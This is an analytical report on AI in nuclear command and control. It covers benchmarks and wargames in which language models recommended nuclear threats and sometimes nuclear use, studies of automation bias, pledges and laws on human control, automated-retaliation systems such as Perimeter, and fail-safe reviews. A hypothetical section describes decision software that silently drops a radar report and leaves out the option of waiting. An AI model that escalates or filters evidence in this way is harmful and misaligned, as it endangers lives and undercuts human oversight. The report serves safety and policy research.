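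In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The researchers shuffled the options each time because models can favour a particular position in a list. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

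The models often contradicted themselves when they answered the same escalation question five times.

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
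| All models | 43% | 24% |

This would matter in a real headquarters. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat, and five staff officers separately ask it the same question. The chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

An officer who already favoured a threat could keep asking the model until it recommended one, then present that answer as independent support. Asking several times and reporting every answer would show whether the answers differed, but consistent answers are not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

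The results depended more on which country was deciding than on the added sentences. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding and in 10% when the United States was. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM. These sentences had no significant effect on the other five models.

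The gap between countries could reflect prejudice or a fair reading of their policies. Some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early, and in a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise never to use them first. The benchmark has no agreed correct answer, so it cannot show which explanation is right. An American staff that used such a model to predict North Korea's next move would also struggle to tell prejudice from a fair reading of policy.

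### Fixed menus and the wording of questions

Jensen and colleagues tested their answer options by repeating some questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Two experts reviewed the models' alternatives from all the scenarios. For 70% of them, at least one expert could match the alternative to the answer the model had usually given before, so the original options covered most of what the models recommended.

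The fixed choices worked much worse for arms control, where the only options had been to cooperate or not. Models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. In the main test, GLM and Gemini had refused to cooperate about 70% of the time. Some of those refusals may have been conditional acceptances that the available options didn't allow.

The language used can also affect a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues posed all their questions in English, but they cite another study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese. An allied headquarters working in two languages could therefore receive different advice from the same software.

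These results apply only to the model versions tested. GPT-5.2 appeared in both Payne's games and the benchmark, but the two tests differed too much to show whether its behaviour was stable. A military version given secret documents and its own instructions might behave differently from any model in the published tests.

### Comparisons with people

GLM chose a nuclear threat in 22% of its answers. That rate is hard to judge because nobody knows how often experts would choose one from the same options. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so much that they would have needed a large sample. Payne's players were all models, so they provide no human comparison either.

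The experiment by Rivera and colleagues had no human participants, although SIPRI cites it for the finding that language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants. Rivera and colleagues only remarked, citing other work, that the models' limited de-escalation was unusual compared with people's behaviour in similar wargames. Because the people and the models played different games, this is weak evidence that models are more aggressive.

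*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, directly compared national-security experts with language models in the same wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions over two moves. The two groups agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or only state the team's decision. The models also failed to reproduce the effect of the players' backgrounds and preferences.

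According to Jensen and colleagues, that game had no nuclear options. The one study here with a proper human comparison therefore cannot show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. Human players are also an imperfect benchmark, because they too know that nobody will die.

### From playing a leader to advising one

In the simulations by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, no person could reject a model's choice. The benchmark asked for recommendations, which is closer to how a staff would use AI, but nobody had to act on them. The effect of real advice depends on both the model and the person who receives it. If *r* is the chance that the model recommends a nuclear threat, *a* the chance that a leader makes the threat after that advice, and *b* the chance that the leader would have made it anyway, the advice adds

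$$r\,(a - b)$$

to the chance of a threat. With *r* at 20%, *a* at 10% and *b* at 5%, that is one percentage point. A model that often recommends threats does little harm if leaders ignore it, and one that rarely does so can still be dangerous if they always obey. The simulations give rough estimates of *r*. Estimating *a* requires experiments on people.

### When people follow the machine

In the largest such experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and whether the advice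 was correct.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge of AI and experience using it, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. A short training course could therefore leave officers more trusting of AI than no course would, although the survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

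However, changing an answer is not always automation bias. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants were right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing can reasonably take advice from a well-tested system.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were the same age and had also been to university. To measure how often each group followed bad advice, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the answer. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

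The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from a well-tested source as after advice from one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain this, but they did not test the training itself. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people.

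Their other main finding is harder to interpret. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, almost match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the count included all of those rounds, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would appear to have rejected correct advice. The difference between the groups in following wrong advice would probably remain even then, because the cadets were better at the task and so had more correct first answers that they could abandon.

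Neither experiment involved much danger or responsibility. The cadets could earn bonus points worth 0.1% of a course for completing a survey that typically took 12 minutes. They worked alone, while nuclear decisions involve several people who can correct or repeat one another's mistakes.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Real operations involve the danger that experiments lack, but they don't allow a controlled comparison. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed its two crew. According to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later, and a Patriot missile hit a US Navy aircraft the following week. Horowitz and Kahn count three deaths from the two hits.

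The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that these shootings made up 18% of Patriot engagements in that phase of the war. That implies about 11 engagements in all, which is consistent with the system having shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the defence secretary, examined the Patriot system's performance in 2003 and 2004. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the army had expected heavy missile attacks, to which people might react too slowly.

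That expectation was so harmful because false alarms make up a larger share of engagements when real missiles are rare. The army's settings suited the war it had planned for but were much worse in the one it fought. Suppose 20,000 friendly flights passed the batteries and the software mistook one in 10,000 for a missile, making two errors. Those errors would be 0.2% of engagements if there were also 900 real missiles, but 18% if there were only nine.

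The crews who trusted the system were also following their army training, so these cases are not simply examples of automation bias. In a report for CNAS, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the army's later work on keeping Patriot operators vigilant, blames a complex mix of human and machine failures. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the laboratory's team recommended giving operators effective control and reconsidering how much expertise a crew needs. Warning officers about automation bias would do little good if their procedures still required them to follow the machine.

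People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### The missing trials

Kahn and colleagues describe their study, which tested students on pictures of aircraft, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. This shows how little evidence there is. They call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces and officers later in their careers, and suggest testing teams as well as individuals. None of the published experiments described here asked trained officers to handle a nuclear crisis under time pressure with a current AI system, though armed forces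 may have run such trials in secret.

A useful trial would randomly assign teams to work with or without AI, and would plant errors in some of the AI's maps, forecasts and recommendations. The teams without AI are essential for comparison, because people also make mistakes on their own. Researchers would also need to vary the time available, since an officer who checks the original sensor data when given an hour may not when given five minutes.

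Even a large trial could not prove that the advice was safe. If 300 teams each received one dangerous recommendation and none followed it, the true rate of following such advice could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The trial would also have to include crises in which the alarming advice was correct, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything the AI told it.

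## Pledges and laws that keep humans in control of nuclear use

Trials with officers and deliberately faulty software would show whether people still exercise judgement when AI advises them. Governments have so far made the simpler promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made this promise in their own name. Some versions cover only the final decision, while others also cover the information used to make it.

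### In the loop, on the loop and in control

Officials usually describe human control by a person's place in the loop that runs from detecting something to acting on it.

| Term | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves an action before the system takes it | Nothing happens |
| Human on the loop | Watches the system and can stop it | The system acts |
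| Meaningful human control | Has enough information, time and authority to judge and to refuse | Depends on the design |

"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, so the table gives only a common reading. According to Su and colleagues, talks on autonomous conventional weapons have shaped this debate. Those talks focus on accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene, but states interpret these differently.

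The last column of the table matters most in a crisis. Suppose an officer under stress fails to respond in time to one alarm in ten. If he is in the loop, an unanswered false alarm causes no launch, but if he is on the loop, one false alarm in ten leads to a launch. In a real attack, having the officer on the loop is the better arrangement, because retaliation can go ahead even if he freezes or dies.

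Su and colleagues note that one country may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop. Two governments could therefore make the same promise and build systems that fail in opposite ways.

### The international statements

| Instrument | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and American statement, 2022 | Every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Political promise |
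| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | Much the same as in 2022 | Voluntary |
| US–China statement, 16 November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | Nuclear command systems as a whole | Recommendation |

In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. The American government made a similar promise in that year's Nuclear Posture Review, its main public statement of nuclear policy. It said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

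Two former American officials describe the origins of that sentence in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast transcript. Chris McGuire says he suggested such a promise at the White House in mid-2021, and that Pentagon officials found it weird and asked why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He thinks it got into the review almost because those officials had bigger problems to deal with. The promise was easy to make because it ruled out something nobody in the Pentagon wanted to do. A new administration could easily withdraw it by writing a new review.

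The REAIM Blueprint, from a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain, repeats the 2022 principle that people should stay involved in everything critical to a nuclear decision. About 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not.

Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes this as a policy that both presidents agreed on. Pranay Vaddi, then responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their separate summaries of the meeting. He still considers that a success after a couple of years of American effort. The sentence is much narrower than the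 2022 statement because it leaves out the work of informing the decision.

The UN resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), has the broadest scope. In it, member states demand "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are eliminated. They also urge nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ensuring that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other states voluntarily how they carry out those policies. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The resolution also put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

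### Votes against a principle they accept

The General Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Britain and France among the opponents. A committee had approved the resolution in November by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

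It is odd that three governments voted against a principle they had announced themselves. The resolution's breadth only partly explains their votes, since their own 2022 wording already covers the information behind a decision. Britain and France do not reject all UN work on military AI. On the same day, the Assembly passed a general resolution on AI in the military domain, which the United States and Russia opposed but Britain and France did not. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) are unsurprised by the nuclear-weapon states' votes and link them to long-standing concerns about regulating how these states use nuclear weapons. Britain and France may prefer to define human control for themselves.

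| State | Own pledge on human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 joint statement and posture review, 2024 statement with China, 2024 law | Against |
| Britain | 2022 joint statement | Against |
| France | 2022 joint statement | Against |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States | Abstained |
| Russia | No formal pledge, but general support for human oversight | Against |
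| India | Silent | Did not vote against |
| Pakistan | Silent | Did not vote against |
| Israel | Silent | Against |
| North Korea | Silent | Against |

Russia is the hardest state to classify. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), Saltini found that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty emphasise human oversight and accept the idea of humans in the loop, though it is unclear how far they mean the same thing. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that Russia has made no public commitment like those of the other four. Counting Russia's general support would raise the total from four states to five.

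A state that has not pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use may have no plans to automate any part of it. North Korea's case is more worrying than the others because its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether officers or machines would carry out the strike.

The UN resolution credits the United States only with the narrow statement it made with China, and attributes the broader wording to France and Britain. This makes it harder to tell which version American officials now consider binding, though it does not prove that Washington has abandoned its 2022 promise.

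### American law

Congress put the principle of human control into law in December 2024, in the annual defence authorisation act. The AGORA database reproduces the text in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Congress gave its opinion that AI could make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient, provided it did not make critical weapons easier to compromise. It then declared a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including checks that an order is genuine and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

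This law is firmer than a posture review, because only Congress can repeal it. But it states policy using the word "should", and it sets no test, penalty or reporting duty. Because "execution" means carrying out a decision, the law most clearly protects the human steps that follow a president's order, such as an officer turning a key. It assumes that the president makes the decision and does not address who or what prepares it.

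MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes stronger rules that Democratic senators proposed in 2026. Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch. Adam Schiff's would write into law an existing Pentagon rule against removing people from nuclear decisions. Kirsten Gillibrand's would restrict AI in the use of nuclear weapons and require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that a fourth senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill. That provision is not specifically about nuclear weapons.

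Slotkin's ban would be much clearer than the 2024 law, so a president could no longer claim that a machine's launch order was compatible with policy. But the ban would cover only the last step, authorising a launch, and the Pentagon could still use AI to recommend one.

### A decision with a missing radar report

Requiring a human to make the final decision on nuclear use may still leave much of the judgment to software. In a hypothetical case, a country's warning system collects 200 sensor readings during a suspected attack. Its software shows the president the ten it ranks as most relevant, eight of which are heat signals that look like missile launches. It estimates a 90% chance that the attack is real, displays 14 minutes left, and offers three retaliation plans of different sizes.

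The software has wrongly classed a radar as broken and left it out, although the radar covers the missiles' path and has detected nothing. The software has also left out the option of waiting, because it ranks plans by how many of the country's own missiles they save from destruction.

Suppose the radar misses only 1% of real attacks and normally detects nothing when there is no attack. A chance of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an attack. The radar's silence divides those odds by 100:

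$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{100} = 0.09, \qquad \frac{0.09}{1+0.09} \approx 8\%$$

The president therefore thinks an attack is nearly certain, although the full evidence makes it unlikely. If he picks the smallest plan and confirms his identity, a human has made the decision. He could refuse, but automation bias makes this less likely, and the screen shows him no reason to.

The country would have kept a promise worded like the US–China one. Whether it kept the 2022 promise would depend on what "involvement" means. Discarding the radar's report was critical to informing the decision. If an officer had approved the software's selection of ten readings without seeing the other 190, a government could claim that a person was involved. It could make a similar claim about "oversight" in the UN resolution.

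The United States requires that both satellites and radars detect an attack before silo missiles launch. That rule would catch this particular error, as long as the software could not override it. None of the pledges requires such a rule.

### Early warning, targeting and conventional detection

The gap in the example is partly deliberate. McGuire told ChinaTalk that people often misquote the American promise as a ban on AI in nuclear command, which he called "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI must be present throughout the command system because it will greatly improve early warning. He believes only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

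This account of the policy's purpose is narrower than the published sentence, which also requires a human in the loop when the information is critical. Summaries tend to omit that requirement. An article in War on the Rocks, for example, describes the American promise only as keeping a human in the loop for nuclear weapons employment.

Saltini found that all five recognised nuclear powers see value in AI for early detection of threats, situational awareness and decision support. They are unlikely to accept a pledge that rules out these uses, so any stronger pledge would have to regulate how AI is used for these purposes.

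American nuclear forces already use AI for some of this work. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse vast amounts of data. The quotation shows that a promise about the launch decision still allows extensive use of AI elsewhere in the same headquarters, but it doesn't show that AI interprets missile warnings, because the command has many tasks besides assessing an attack.

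Targeting happens even further from the moment of decision, because staff prepare nuclear war plans long before any crisis. A president with a few minutes to respond can do little more than choose among these plans. If software has ranked the targets, it has helped determine those options. Kimball worries that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of both the plans and the decisions that depend on them.

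No pledge covers AI detection for conventional strikes. A state could use AI to find a rival's mobile launchers and destroy them with conventional missiles without deciding to use nuclear weapons. It would keep every promise in the table of international statements, but the rival would still lose part of its second-strike force. The UN resolution would not prevent this either, because it deals with the command systems of nuclear weapons, not conventional targeting networks.

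When one tracking model serves both air-defence crews and nuclear commanders, a government can call it conventional and exempt it from the pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use, or call it nuclear and accept oversight of a system that fires interceptors in seconds. Kimball notes that in October 2024 the head of Strategic Command welcomed AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Closer integration would create more systems that governments could classify either way.

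A state also can't check whether another is keeping its promise. Vaddi says that putting the shared statements into practice would require understanding how each country's armed forces use AI, which each keeps secret. A filter that drops a radar report is harder to check for than a physical launch key, because it is a few lines of code among millions.

### Perimeter and the case for automated retaliation

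Some people argue that keeping humans in control is itself dangerous, because an enemy can kill them. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to address this risk. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as semi-autonomous, although people often call it automatic. Someone had to switch it on before it could operate.

1. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
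2. If they detected one, the system checked its communications link to the Soviet leaders.
3. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and gave launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

The officer then had to decide, so there was a human in the loop. It is doubtful that he had meaningful control, since he would have been cut off from his superiors and responding to a machine's warning that his country was under nuclear attack. The system may still be active in some form.

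Perimeter was safer than launch on warning in one respect. It waited for an explosion, so a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983 could not set it off. Leaders who trusted it could also ignore a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning was real and they were killed. But its two checks, for a nuclear explosion and for a lost communications link, were not fully independent. An explosion in Moscow could also destroy the link, so a single bomb planted there by terrorists might have satisfied both conditions.

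In August 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed a system like this. They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones might destroy the command system before a president could respond. They reasoned that if retaliation was certain anyway, an enemy would gain nothing by striking first at the president. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter fundamentally defensive and treat this proposal as similar in purpose.

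The argument is strongest for a country that could lose its leaders and communications in one blow. The United States is less vulnerable than most because its submarines at sea would survive and could carry out a late order. It has also protected against the loss of a president by delegating launch authority. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study, that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. Delegation to officers has its own risks, but an officer can notice that something makes no sense.

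The proposed automated system would have to prevent more nuclear wars than it causes by mistake. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack meant to kill the American leadership is 1 in 10,000, and the system would halve it. It would then prevent one nuclear war every 20,000 years on average, so it must cause fewer than one in that time. Showing this with 95% confidence from the system's record alone would take about 60,000 years of operation without a false launch. Engineers could simulate those years, but only with attacks and faults they had thought of.

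Critics raised other objections at the time. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Strangelove redux* (2019) reports that Horowitz counted automation bias against the idea. A third country or a terrorist group that hacked the system might also start a war between its enemies. Automated systems can also fail faster than people can react. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a government cannot reverse a nuclear launch.

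### An experiment on automated threats

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten others rather than to protect itself. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because the other driver can see that he can't swerve. Like an ordinary driver's threat not to swerve, a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed enemy is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that handing the decision to a computer might make the threat easier to believe.

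They tested this in Britain with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the weapons. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

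The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. Its text said explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, left out that sentence because a real system might let a person override the computer. Each member of the public read one of two versions, chosen at random. The third study, in October 2024, used the second study's wording with 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order.

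The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers compared with the ordinary nuclear threat.

| Outcome | Public, study 1 (800) | Public, study 2 (about 1,060) | MPs (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO acts | Up 12 points | Up | No significant change, about 39% in both |
| Support for NATO military action | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down 9 points |
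| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed military action, compared with 11% of the others. Overall support for action was between 42% and 47% in the two groups, so a large share of each was willing to defy Putin.

The MPs became less willing to act even though they did not think nuclear use had become more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. The MPs may also have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was unprecedented. Reading both versions may also have drawn their attention to the one difference between them. The sample is small, and a fall of 9 points among 117 MPs is equivalent to 10 or 11 people changing sides.

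Together, the three studies are fair evidence that automation can strengthen a threat, but its effect varies with the group and the question. Schwartz and Horowitz also tested an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear weapons, and it was less believable and less effective than both nuclear threats. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the automated one made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, which could hurt Russia in the long run. The first study found no significant difference in these attitudes between the automated threat and the ordinary nuclear one.

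The participants also knew from the story that the system was on, which real governments would not know for certain. If a government thought there was only a 30% chance that it was on, and otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one, the 12-point effect would shrink to about 4 points. Russia could try to prove its claim with a public test, but that would also help its enemies look for weaknesses in the system.

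The system would also endanger Russia. Unlike Perimeter, which required a nuclear explosion, the system in the story reacts to aircraft and missiles that have not yet hit anything. If NATO flew 100 sorties a day in the region and the software misidentified one in 10,000 as the start of an attack, it would launch a nuclear weapon by mistake after about 100 days on average. NATO might have backed down by then, but Russia would still face retaliation for a strike nobody had ordered.

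## Proposed safeguards for warning, detection and decision support

A fail-safe review is meant to show a government where its own systems might fail, which a promise to keep humans in control does not do. Engineers call a system fail-safe if a broken part leaves it in a harmless state. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces one of the first nuclear uses of the term to a 1958 US Air Force memo. The memo described bombers that could take off on a warning but would continue to their targets only on a specific order, so they would turn back if the radio failed.

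The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has campaigned since 2020 for every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for new reviews that take AI into account.

### The two American reviews

The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, set up the first in the early 1990s at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, who later co-founded NTI. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, examined whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and still carry out an authorised order in time. To stay independent, the committee heard from experts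 outside government, took account of dissenting views and used red teams to look for weaknesses.

The two requirements conflict. A coded lock that keeps a rogue crew from firing a submarine's missiles also stops a loyal crew that never receives the code. The committee studied such locks, and the navy had apparently fitted them by 1996 or 1997. The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. These could save a city, but an enemy who stole the codes could use them to destroy missiles launched in a real retaliation.

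Andreasen (2024) writes in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that the commission authorised more than 50 steps. Outsiders can confirm only one major step, the locks, because the government still keeps most of the findings secret.

Congress ordered a second review in December 2021, covering the weapons, the command system and the warning systems. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, one aim was to prevent mistaken use after a false warning of attack. Berghofer describes the reviewers as semi-independent, meaning they had access to secret information but did not work for the nuclear forces.

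The review ended in 2024, too early to examine the AI tools the Pentagon is only now buying, such as the threat-analysis software it asked companies to propose in September 2026. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says that Congress has heard the review's results, though Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not. She also noted that the Trump administration had said nothing in public about acting on them.

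| State | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| United States | Independent reviews in 1990–92 and 2022–24 |
| France | A section of the defence code sets out safeguards. Officials report to parliament and last made a substantial update in 2024 |
| Britain | A secretive group appears to audit the deterrent's weaknesses. The government is researching the risks of AI in sensitive uses |
| China, India, Pakistan | Experts and officials have attended workshops on reviews |
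| Russia, Israel, North Korea | No known review |

Interest in India has gone slightly beyond the workshops. *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific*, a collection from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), includes a September 2026 proposal by Sanjay Mahindru for an Indian nuclear risk reduction review. The proposal is his own and not government policy.

### How AI changes a review

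NTI thinks AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. An inspector can take a coded lock apart, but an AI model may affect intelligence reports, cyber defence and target lists at once, and its developer may change it a few months later. NTI adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials don't understand the models, so a review needs both kinds of expert.

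*Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary by Nikita Gryazin, suggests what the reviewers should test: whether somebody could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt or override the software. The reviewers could put one false missile report into a conventional network and count how many nuclear offices receive it as separate confirmation. This would expose shared errors of the kind that make one mislabelled convoy look like three independent reports.

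A state can carry out a review without a treaty or anyone else's consent. But this also means other states cannot check whether the review was honest or whether the government fixed the problems. The state's own legislature can, if it receives classified briefings. A review probably costs little compared with new missiles, though the repairs may be expensive.

Governments have good reason to keep the results secret, since a list of weaknesses would be very useful to an enemy. Berghofer argues that a state can describe its oversight system without revealing the weaknesses, as France does. French officials, however, consider their arrangements specific to France and tend to avoid the term "fail-safe". Some states without nuclear weapons worry that nuclear powers will offer safer arsenals as a substitute for disarmament.

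### Independent sensors and several approvals

The American rule requiring both satellite and radar detection before a silo launch guards against a single faulty sensor. AI makes this rule harder to apply, because the software interpreting data from the two sensors must be independent too. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks could make the same mistake.

Requiring several people to approve a launch protects against a bad decision by one person. NTI cites the two-person rule, under which nobody can launch or detonate a weapon alone. An American president can still order a launch alone under this rule. Andreasen suggests that the United States could place guardrails around that authority.

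Suppose each approver would accept a false alarm 10% of the time and, in a real attack, would have a 5% chance of being dead or out of reach.

| Rule | Accepts a false alarm | Cannot respond to a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 5% |
| Two people must both agree | 1% | 10% |
| Two out of three must agree | 3% | 0.7% |

Requiring two out of three people to agree does better than relying on one leader in both respects, but only if they judge independently. If they all read the same AI summary, the chance of accepting a false alarm could stay close to 10%. Gryazin therefore wants decision-makers to know when AI has produced an assessment, to be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and to have the time and authority to ignore it.

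Auditors could check these rules during exercises, although a foreign government could not. The main drawback is that the rules take time to follow. If reaching a second person takes three of the 14 minutes in the North Dakota case, the president has 11 left, which supporters of launch on warning may consider too few.

Removing the need for a fast launch would help more. Gryazin supports de-alerting missiles so that they take longer to fire. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, similarly wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. However, de-alerted missiles are easier to destroy before launch, and a state that returned them to alert in a crisis could appear to be preparing an attack.

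### Testing, risk levels and bans

An immature warning system can produce false alarms or miss real attacks. Su and colleagues suggest that national regulators set higher standards for AI that may become part of nuclear or related systems. They base this on the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts civilian systems by risk and gives providers of riskier ones more duties. They do not define risk levels for nuclear forces.

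| Use of AI | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Predicting when a missile lorry needs repair | Ordinary software tests |
| Searching satellite pictures for launchers | Independent tests, and a person checks each find |
| Merging missile-warning data | Tests with missing and deceived sensors, and original readings on display |
| Authorising a nuclear launch | Banned |

Agreeing on a test standard is easier than proving that a system meets it. To show with 95% confidence that a model raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without a false alarm. An update to the model could make the earlier results irrelevant. Kimball wants regular reports from military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent audits of their safeguards. The reports and audits would at least reveal when a model had changed since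 its last test.

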